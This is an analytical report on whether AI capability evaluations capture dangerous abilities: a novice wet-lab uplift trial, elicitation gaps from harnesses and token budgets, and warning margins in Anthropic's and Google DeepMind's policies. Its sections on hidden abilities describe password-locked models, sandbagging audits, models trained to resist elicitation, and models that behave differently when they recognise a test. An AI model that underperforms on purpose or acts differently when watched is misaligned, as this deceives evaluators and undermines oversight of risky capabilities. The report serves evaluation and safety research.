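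The result surprised people because models of the same generation had done so well on benchmarks. Righetti, writing for METR (2026), noted that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The questions came from the image-based Virology Capabilities Test, on which Opus 4 had also beaten the experts' average.

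In such a test, an expert has already done much of the difficult work by noticing that something went wrong, picking out the relevant details and describing them in the right terms. A beginner at the bench may not know that the cells look unhealthy, let alone how to ask about it. The test also ends with the answer, whereas a beginner still has to judge whether the answer is right and then follow it in the lab by hand.

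Testing people who use the model, rather than the model alone, removes part of this gap. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices on written and computer-based biology problems, with and without AI. Access to AI raised their accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. (The headline figure of 4.16 times compares odds.) So novices can get useful answers from these models when somebody else has written the question. The only problems where AI didn't help were a set of long virology problems, on which the group with AI scored 0.534 and the group without it 0.582, no real difference.

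Trials of written plans resemble the threat somewhat more closely, because participants have to decide what to ask. OpenAI published an early one in January 2024, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Some had GPT-4 and the internet, and the others had only the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Neither this study nor Anthropic's planning trial of Opus 4 could test hands-on skill.

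Developers are still adding tests that need no laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. These tasks are closer to daily laboratory work than questions about the tidy charts in published papers, but no human has to act on the agent's conclusions.

The laboratory trial also left out parts of a real attack, which made success easier. The organisers supplied the building, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. They simplified the DNA task and kept the tasks separate, so nobody had to carry one project through from start to finish. But participants had only 156 hours, worked alone and could not study at home, while a determined group could take a year. Righetti wrote that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate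 the real effect.

### Where the help was lost

One explanation for the gap between the test scores and the trial is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up by watching and doing. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the techniques. But more than half of the internet group grew cells successfully, a task that researchers usually learn from a mentor because it requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. The cell-growing results support their argument, but it is hard to call the barrier a myth when about 94 percent of the participants failed to complete three simplified tasks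 in eight weeks.

Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. The AI group's belief in the models' usefulness fell between weeks two and eight, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Heavier users of the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

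*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis published in November 2026, found a more basic cause. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans looked at the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task, on which the AI group had done slightly worse than the internet group. Before starting laboratory work, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join and how. This could be worked out on a computer, and the reanalysts expected the models to be good at it.

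The original analysis recorded 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several pieces of DNA that included the right ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. Their success rate at the hands-on stage was 41 percent, about twice the 21 percent implied by the original coding. The 29 may have been the more able participants, so better advice might not have brought the others up to the same rate. Still, about half of those who requested materials failed because they used the wrong DNA or method, which had nothing to do with their manual skill.

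This makes it harder to treat the trial as a contest between book knowledge and practical skill. A benchmark reports an average over many questions, so a model can beat the experts by getting most of them right. In a chain of laboratory steps, one wrong answer can spoil weeks of work, and a novice has no good way to tell which answer was wrong.

### Eight months from trial to publication

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared on 18 February 2026. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Participants received GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, too late for either to influence the results much. By the time the paper appeared, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

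Preparing the trial took longer than running it. According to Righetti's post for METR, four people worked on the project for over a year. It cost $1.9 million, which is within the range of the better biology benchmarks (he estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and gave $2.9 million for LAB-Bench). He thought skilled staff were scarcer than money. Companies typically plan to release a model between a few days and a few weeks after training ends. If a trigger depended on a trial like this one, the developer would learn the result months after customers had started using the model.

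Righetti proposed running large trials about twice a year to check what the quick tests mean, while developers continue to run the quick tests on every model. Developers would build their safeguards before a trial showed a need for them. He accepted that this works only if the risk in the meantime is tolerable and a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it has already released. A company cannot do this once it has published a model's weights, because it cannot take them back.

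Newer models may well help beginners more. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found in the transcripts and handle badly written questions better. This suggests that the advice has improved, but beginners might still fail to use it. In November 2026, the researchers who reanalysed the trial still described laboratory studies with more advanced models as future work. Active Site says it intends to repeat its trial.

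### How far the result should reassure

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 percent.

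These errors are good evidence that people had read too much into the models' scores on knowledge tests. The forecasts were also too high for the group without AI, so part of the mistake was about beginners in general. But forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, and the trial found no increase close to that. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the results, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Thirty did not change their estimate, and nine raised it.

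That modest change seems about right for mid-2025 models. The trial is much less reassuring about the models of late 2026, because some of the failures came from errors that better models can correct. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The forecasters expected only 7 percent of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial, but many of them had just been badly wrong about the first one.

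A repeat of the same size would, like this trial, usually miss a doubling of the success rate. It would very probably detect a fivefold effect, with 25 percent succeeding against 5 percent, a result that the forecasters said would raise their median estimate of the outbreak risk to 0.7 percent. Righetti gave a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a future result that people could now interpret, thanks to the baseline from this trial. That is about the smallest gain that a trial with 76 people per group can reliably detect.

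If stronger safeguards were required only after proof of significant help, the weaker ones would have stayed in place after this trial. Anthropic's 2025 rule put the burden of proof on the company, so a result that did not rule out a doubling would not clearly have been enough to avoid the stronger safeguards. Even a trial with 560 people might not have shown which safeguards were needed without an agreed figure for significant help.

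## Experiments on how much ability a test can miss

The beginners in the laboratory trial probably got less out of the models than was possible. Professional evaluators can too. If they choose a poor prompt or stop a run too early, a model fails a task it could have completed, and they record a lack of ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what the model could do with better elicitation. Researchers have measured it by testing one model under several conditions, and by deliberately hiding an ability in a model to see whether anyone can recover it.

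### Why a score is a lower bound

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does the task well with the prompts the evaluators used. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. A prompt doesn't count if it supplies the ability, for example by including a French dictionary in a test of French vocabulary. Nobody can try every reasonable prompt, so a score is a lower bound on ability unless the model has memorised the answers.

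The number of attempts also matters. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of solving the task at least once in 20 attempts. A few failures are weak evidence that a model can't do a task, since a model that succeeds 45 percent of the time will still fail five times in a row about one time in 20.

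Evaluators can also give the model tools, such as a web browser, or improve the harness, the software that passes it instructions and keeps track of its work. They can let it use more computing power, usually counted in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. Or they can fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the task. Even the scoring rule can change the result, as it did when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

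### An early estimate, and an omission at Anthropic

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts such improvements on a common scale. If a model trained with computing power C reaches a certain score with a calculator, and a similar model without one would need C′ to match it, the "compute-equivalent gain" from the calculator is C′ ÷ C. One example is Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. Fine-tuning Toolformer used about 0.1 percent as much computing power as its original training.

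Most of the techniques that could be measured had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, required no training and had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks. Generating 100 answers and having a second model choose the best had a gain above 26 on a mathematics benchmark, but made each answer about 200 times as expensive.

These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's experiments, could often calculate only a minimum, and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains were also mostly specific to one kind of task, whereas more training tends to help with everything. Developers have since built several of the techniques into their models and products, so the estimates apply to an earlier generation of models. But the estimates were available when Anthropic ran its first tests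 under its policy.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of those tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. According to the change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), these included chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N sampling, in which evaluators take the best of several answers. The company believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and said it had begun to track such gaps systematically. Outsiders could not check this because Anthropic had recorded the limitations in an internal report. Anthropic may well have been right about its 2024 models, which were probably far below its thresholds, but leaving out these techniques could have changed the conclusion for a model close to a threshold.

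### Abilities hidden on purpose

An ordinary test can't show how much ability it missed, because nobody knows the model's true ability. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by training "password-locked" models, which answer well when the prompt contains a password and imitate a much weaker model when it does not. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password, using the score with the password to determine how much there was to recover.

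The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code. When answers were long, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each short answer contains so little information. On the code explanations, the models never regained the performance they had with the password, however many reference answers the team used, probably because the models couldn't imitate those answers well. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered only part of the ability.

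The team also tried reinforcement learning, in which evaluators only have to recognise a good answer and reward it. This recovered most of the ability if the examples it started from were not too poor. If a model is better at a task than any human expert, nobody can write it a good demonstration, so fine-tuning may be unreliable in a case that matters a great deal for capability thresholds.

Hofstätter and colleagues also used models with hidden abilities to compare elicitation techniques in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). The aim of both projects was to recover an ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues asked whether evaluators could tell which models were underperforming. They came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, and from Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit.

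One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. The other three were honest but could have odd habits, such as switching languages, meant to mislead investigators. A second team, acting as the investigators, had 160 hours of working time to find the two that underperformed. It studied transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the underperforming models and suspected all three honest ones.

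The investigators then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored both underperforming models to full performance, which prompting had not reliably done. It also raised the scores of some honest models, so the investigators still misclassified three of the five models.

This result is more encouraging for capability triggers than the investigators' record. A developer can train every model on a demonstration and use the higher score, without knowing whether a low score came from deliberate underperformance or a bad prompt. But the demonstration has to come from a task on which the model underperforms, since training on other tasks did not help. Taylor and colleagues also warned that locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms for its own reasons. They added that their ten models, including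 five from a trial round, were too few to give a detection rate.

Two papers tried to recover hidden abilities by changing a model's internal activity. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that copying part of the internal activity of an honest version into an underperforming model worked as well as fine-tuning and needed no training. Evaluators testing a real model would not have an honest version to copy from. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) reports that switching off the components whose connections changed most when a model underperformed recovered some ability and left honest performance almost intact. Both techniques require access to the inside of the model, which customers and many outside testers don't have.

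### Two scores on one day

A test can miss much of an ordinary model's ability even when none of it has been hidden. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and goals for itself. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both results on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 percent with one and 99.9 percent with the other (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

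The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The second harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condense long conversations. The better result, from the second harness, cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard one. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the second harness, well above its best score in the standard one.

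OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same problem in July. GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores had puzzled the company, which found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages as the game went on. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

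Differences like these also distort comparisons between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that many headlines, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol's figure came from the standard harness. ARC Prize keeps that harness to treat all companies alike, which is a good reason when ranking models, but a model's higher score is the relevant one for finding out whether it has crossed a threshold.

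Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results on 68 statements from open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had one attempt at each statement, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then made further, less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different versions of the harness, and the total rose to five.

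Each successful run on the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384, so the official $300 limit would have stopped all of them. Luck also played a part, since two of the three problems were each solved in only one of three attempts. Although Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all its attempts, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run, 63 problems remained unsolved.

Even five may undercount the problems for which Astra could find a correct argument. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Adamczewski and Bloom warn in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a model may find a correct argument but fail to formalise it, so the scores could substantially understate mathematical ability. By 29 October, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of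 those solutions came from a large release of proofs that OpenAI produced with a different model, so they don't measure how much of Astra's ability Epoch AI missed.

### How computing budgets change cyber scores

The best measurements for dangerous abilities come from cyber security. In March 2026 AISI and the security company Irregular tested models with much higher token limits than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8 percent of AISI's tasks went unsolved until it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

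Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the token budget. AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. On those figures, each doubling adds a little over five points. If a policy set its trigger at 20 percent, this model would be below it at 2 million tokens and reach it at around 14 million.

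The effect on time horizons is even larger. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (mid-2026) reports that, for the newest models, the length of cyber task that a model completes 80 percent of the time rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget than older ones, so the trend over the previous year was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An evaluator who keeps the old budget may therefore underestimate both how close a model is to a threshold and how soon it will be reached.

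AISI knew that its usual cap of 2.5 million tokens lowered the scores. It said in May that it kept the cap to compare models, and because without the cap the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate their time horizons.

Larger budgets don't help everywhere. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks outside cyber security. They compared scores at the usual published budget with scores at a much larger one, and each model's first submitted answer with its best after repeated submissions.

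| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
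| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The two gains overlap, so they can't be added. The budget gains also varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. On the two software benchmarks, the usual budget was already large, so there was little left to gain. On HealthBench, the models stopped improving within a small budget, but letting them answer again still raised their scores. An evaluator who had tried only longer runs would have concluded that the first score was close to the models' limit.

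### When a model recognises the test

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. The Infobae news report *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (December 2026) describes OpenAI's finding that each generation of its models is better at spotting tests. OpenAI warned that this could lead it to overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use.

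OpenAI researchers compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real work. All six respected them less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models succeeded in 61 percent of attempts when they correctly worked out what the test measured, but in only 23 percent when they guessed the opposite purpose. The researchers cautioned that they had matched tests to real cases only approximately. They were also studying behaviour, not ability. Still, the result suggests that a model can do badly on a test because it has misread the test's purpose, without intending to deceive.

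This weakens any claim to have ruled an ability out, which depends on the model having performed at its best. Further training is the best check available, but Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models could be specially trained to resist attempts to draw out their abilities through reinforcement learning.

### Remedies

Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", which means applying protections at a lower level of ability than the one considered hazardous. The difficulty is choosing its size. A larger computing budget added 0.3 points on HealthBench, while a better harness added 37 points on ARC-AGI-3, so an allowance of ten points would have been needlessly strict in one case and far too small in the other. An allowance based on last year's models may also be too small for this year's, because newer models gain more from larger budgets. (Developers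 need a separate margin for the growth in ability between one round of tests and the next.)

Evaluators can replace part of the guesswork by testing at increasing computing budgets until the score stops rising. AISI is trying to define the smallest budget at which this happens and to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones. This would reduce the allowance the developer needs to make for additional computing power, but the developer would still need one for better harnesses and for techniques that nobody has invented yet.

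Fine-tuning has the strongest experimental support, and Taylor and colleagues recommend it as the short-term defence against underperformance. It requires a correct demonstration of the task, which in a weapons test may mean writing out part of the dangerous answer. It also requires the developer to let evaluators train the model, which testers can't do if they only have a few days of access through a shared connection.

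Outside evaluators help because different people try different things. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that two outsiders were the first to get a solution to one of the benchmark's open mathematics problems, using GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI then found that three other models could solve it at least some of the time. But on ARC-AGI-3, the outside evaluator had the weaker harness, and the developer knew which settings its models needed. OpenAI had a reason to look for those settings, since the low score was bad publicity. When a test measures a dangerous ability, a low score can let a developer avoid adding safeguards, so it has less reason to look for better settings. Outside evaluators therefore need the developer's best harness as well as the freedom to build their own.

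### What a real attacker could get

One objection to testing for the most a model can do is that few attackers could draw out that much ability. The laboratory trial supports this objection, since many participants never even showed the models a photograph. A developer that ran only such tests might restrict a useful product because of an ability that a beginner would never draw out.

The scoring adds to this concern, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its submitted answers was right. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success rates without feedback fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, but only 9 when it was not. An attacker trying to break into a computer finds out quickly whether an exploit works, unlike a novice growing a virus.

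The objection is much weaker in cyber security. AISI found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million in simulated attacks on whole networks improved performance by up to 59 percent, and the operator needed no particular technical skill to do this. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex already used the settings that raised Sol's score, so the official test had given the model less help than an ordinary customer gets.

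How much elicitation is enough therefore depends on the attacker in the threat model. McFadyen and colleagues suggest using scores at low budgets to judge what poorly resourced attackers could do and scores at high budgets for well-resourced ones. A sensible test for a threshold about amateurs would use a good public harness, a modest budget and only the feedback an amateur could get. For a threshold about states or thieves who could fine-tune stolen weights, evaluators would also need to fine-tune the model. They will need to repeat the amateur test often, because AISI expects the cost per token to keep falling, which would put today's expensive runs within an amateur's budget.

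## Warning margins at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Even a perfect test shows only what a model can do when it is tested. Before the next test, the developer may train the model further or build a stronger one, and safeguards take time to prepare. Developers have therefore tried to act while a model is still some distance below the threshold. This distance is the warning margin, which the companies call a safety buffer.

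Anthropic's first policy scheduled tests by how much a model had grown, and set them to trigger a warning before the model reached a capability threshold. Google DeepMind places an alert level below each threshold and tests again when a model has changed enough. Both approaches depend on an estimate of how fast dangerous abilities grow.

### Six times the effective compute

In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous abilities every three months, and also after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", even in the middle of a training run. The company meant the tests to trigger slightly below the level of ability that worried it, and aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute.

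Effective compute is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to train a model without improvements in method. If a developer uses three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

The developer estimates this number by working out how performance rises with computing power for a baseline method, then calculating how much more computing power the baseline would need to match the new model. In 2023 Anthropic suggested measuring performance by a model's error in predicting text. By March 2025 it planned to use a weighted mix of datasets from relevant fields such as coding and science, though it called the method an open research question. The measure did not cover later gains from better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, so the policy used calendar time to account for them.

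The sixfold buffer was larger than the fourfold interval so that training could continue while the tests ran. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the tests trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units passes, and its next test is due at 396. Effective compute can then grow by another factor of about 1.5 before the model reaches 600. If the real buffer is only threefold, the model becomes dangerous at 300, before the second test.

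In the worst case, the interval and the training during the tests use up the whole buffer, but Anthropic also relied on it to cover weak elicitation. If a model already on sale turned out to be able to pass the tests, the company would stop offering it to new customers, but it expected that the buffer would make withdrawing the model unnecessary in most cases. Overlooking one of the stronger techniques that Davidson and colleagues measured could use up nearly all of a sixfold buffer.

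After a trigger, Anthropic would switch on the stronger protections for the model's weights before training any further, if they were ready. If they weren't, it would pause training and investigate whether the test had been too cautious. If the model was far below the threshold, the company could write new tests, but it had to amend the policy before training resumed. If the model was close, training would stay paused until the protections were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

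### Anthropic drops the number

The buffer lasted about a year. In an October 2024 review, included in its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It wrote that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought this posed minimal risk while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

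The prediction was hard because setting a sixfold buffer in biology requires knowing what score a model will get when it is still a factor of six away from being dangerous. Evaluators had no model that they knew to be above the threshold, so they could not check which score corresponded to it.

Anthropic also reported that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay had allowed better elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one encouraged rushed work. As before, a fourfold increase in effective compute would require a full assessment, and so would six months of accumulated improvements. The new policy replaced the sixfold buffer with a written case that the model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic had to allow for improvements in the months after testing, including those a thief might make to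 a stolen model, but it conceded that estimating them was "very difficult given the state of research today".

The policy allowed the Responsible Scaling Officer to be stricter when a model was just below the threshold, by limiting further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. But this was optional, and the officer had to know that the model was that close to the threshold.

The version that took effect in July 2026 has neither the fourfold rule nor a numerical buffer. Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report assessing the dangers of its models every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose relevant risks it has already analysed. If it determines that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days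 to publish such an analysis.

The policy gives no number for "significantly", so a series of modest improvements might never require a separate analysis. A Risk Report can also describe the company as it was 30 days before publication, so with six months between reports, the latest one could be seven months out of date just before the next is published. The system cards that Anthropic publishes with new models provide some of the more recent information.

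### Google DeepMind's alert levels

When Google DeepMind (2024) launched its framework in May 2024, it promised to test its models often enough to have warning before one reached a dangerous level of capability. It calls these levels Critical Capability Levels. Each one describes the minimum abilities a model would need to play a part in a severe harm, such as a major cyber attack.

Each critical level has an alert threshold below it. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an alert should go off when a model might reach the critical level before its next full assessment. The right threshold therefore depends on the testing schedule. If ability could triple between assessments, the threshold must be at one third of the critical level or lower. Google says it may test more often or move the thresholds if progress becomes too fast for the existing buffer.

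Google does not assess its models on a fixed schedule. It runs a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It assesses a later version again if that version has meaningful new abilities or performs much better, and the change could undermine Google's earlier reasons for considering the risk acceptable. This timing is sensible for abilities that matter only after release, but it gives less protection against the theft of an unreleased model.

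Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an alert for cyber security in 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set one off for chemical and biological risks. Later Gemini models have also set off alerts. Google did not conclude from these alerts that the models had reached the critical levels. An alert is meant to go off while a model is still below the critical level, so what happens after an alert depends on the second judgement, about how far below that level the model is.

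Google's rules leave much of that judgement to the company. After an alert, it assesses how close the model is to the critical level, consulting internal and external experts as needed, and draws up a response plan. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) mentioned extra assessments as a possible response when a model was still "quite distant" from the critical level. The April 2026 version says instead that the plan may include updating the alert threshold if the model is still distant and the risks are acceptable.

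This is reasonable because an alert set too low will go off for every new model, and people will start to ignore it. But a company that can raise the alert after a model has set it off can also keep postponing the stronger safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the same correction, but the company first had to pause training and change a public document. Google's text does not require either step.

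The 2026 version also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harms that are significant but less than severe. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as AI research and misalignment. When a model reaches one, Google must assess the remaining risk and apply proportionate safeguards. These levels could reduce the burden of a false alarm, since a developer can respond to early evidence with moderate measures and keep the most demanding ones for stronger evidence.

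### How much can change between tests

An ability that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d* over *t* months. Suppose a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, doubles every four months. Over six months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.8. If it doubles every 89 days instead, it grows about fourfold over the same period.

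The margin also has to cover any growth in the ability while the developer finishes the tests and applies the safeguards.

| Period the margin must cover | Growth if ability doubles every 4 months | Growth if ability doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months between tests | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 6 months between tests | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| 6 months, plus 1 month to respond | 3.4 times | 5.2 times |
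| 6 months, plus 3 months to respond | 4.8 times | 8.4 times |

On these assumptions, a model that can handle three-hour tasks today could handle tasks longer than eight hours by the next test, six months later. If the threshold is eight hours, an alert set at three hours would come too late.

These factors are not directly comparable with Anthropic's old buffer, because a sixfold increase in effective compute does not necessarily produce a sixfold increase in time horizon. But the table shows that if time horizons double every four months, Anthropic's decision to double the interval between tests in 2024 raised the possible growth between them from 1.7 to 2.8 times. Better elicitation may have justified the longer interval, but a larger margin was then needed, just as Anthropic stopped setting a numerical one.

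### The forecast beneath the margin

The doubling time is a forecast, and small errors in it have large effects. Over a margin that has to last seven months, capabilities would grow 3.4 times with a four-month doubling time, 5 times with a three-month one, and 2.6 times with a five-month one. So if the forecast could be off by a month in either direction, the highest growth the developer has to plan for is nearly twice the lowest.

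Test conditions can also change the forecast. On AISI's cyber tasks, a larger token budget made the trend 60 percent steeper. The same increase in slope would shorten a four-month doubling time to two and a half months and raise growth over six months from 2.8 times to about 5.3 times. A margin based on the smaller budget would then be about half the size it needs to be.

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic prepared an internal forecast before each training run, including the chance that the model would need the next safety level. These forecasts were meant to inform executives and the board, and did not bind the company. The 2025 policy required informal estimates of how much elicitation would improve and how a model would score on the same tasks in the next round of tests. Anthropic hoped to improve these estimates until it could rely on them for judgements about risk, which implies that it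 could not yet do so.

Setting a margin also requires predicting what test scores imply about harm, as well as forecasting the scores themselves. Forecasters got this wrong for the laboratory trial, when they overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI. They erred on the side of caution, but future forecasts could underestimate the danger.

### Why a smooth average can hide a jump

Average performance across a large set of tasks tends to improve gradually, because some skills improve while others don't. A dangerous skill may be only a tiny part of that average. If the average covers 100 equally weighted skills and one of them jumps from 5 to 65 percent, the average rises by only 0.6 percentage points, so a developer tracking only the average would miss the jump.

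Both companies have used broad measures to decide when to run more specific tests. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic tracked effective compute on a mix of datasets, though it chose datasets related to its thresholds. Google looks at general benchmarks and features such as a model's size to decide whether a new version needs a full assessment. It may add a useful check by running lightweight versions of its dangerous-capability tests, but its framework does not require them every time.

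A jump can also come from the structure of the task. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model has the same independent chance of success at each. At 80 percent per step, it completes the attack about 1 percent of the time. At 90 percent it succeeds 12 percent of the time, and at 95 percent, 36 percent. The model has improved steadily at every step, but its score on a test that counts only complete attacks stays near zero and then rises sharply.

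Evaluators can anticipate this kind of jump if they score the steps separately. On Anthropic's long virology tasks, for example, the subtask scores would give an earlier warning than the all-or-nothing result. This works less well if the model lacks one essential skill and then acquires it suddenly, because scores on the other steps don't indicate when that will happen. In 2024 Anthropic cited smooth improvement as a reason not to worry about its missing buffer, but in August 2026 its *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation of its misalignment assessment that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

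### Whether margins rescue a noisy measurement

Margins are useful because it is easier to tell that a model is close to a threshold than whether it has crossed it. Anthropic could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 was above its biology threshold, but it could tell that the model was not comfortably below it. A developer that acts at that point does not need a precise score. It can also prepare safeguards early, which shortens its response time and so reduces the margin it needs. A false alarm matters less if the next model will need the same safeguards anyway, as with Opus 4.

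The argument against warning margins is that a margin is only as reliable as the forecast used to set its size, and noise in the test reduces it. Suppose the alert is set at one third of the threshold, but the test understates ability by half. When the alert goes off, the model's real ability is already at two thirds of the threshold, so the threefold margin has shrunk to 1.5. To restore it, the developer would have to set the alert at one sixth of the threshold, where it would go off for many more harmless models.

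This objection shows that a margin cannot make up for not knowing how a test relates to the danger. Where evaluators can measure an ability repeatedly on a continuous scale, as in much of cyber security, they can compare each forecast with the next result and enlarge the margin when the forecasts prove wrong. In biology they have few comparable measurements of what people can do with a model, so a factor such as six is mostly a guess, however precise it looks. A developer can still choose a cautious level for biology, but it should present the choice as a judgement about how much risk to accept.

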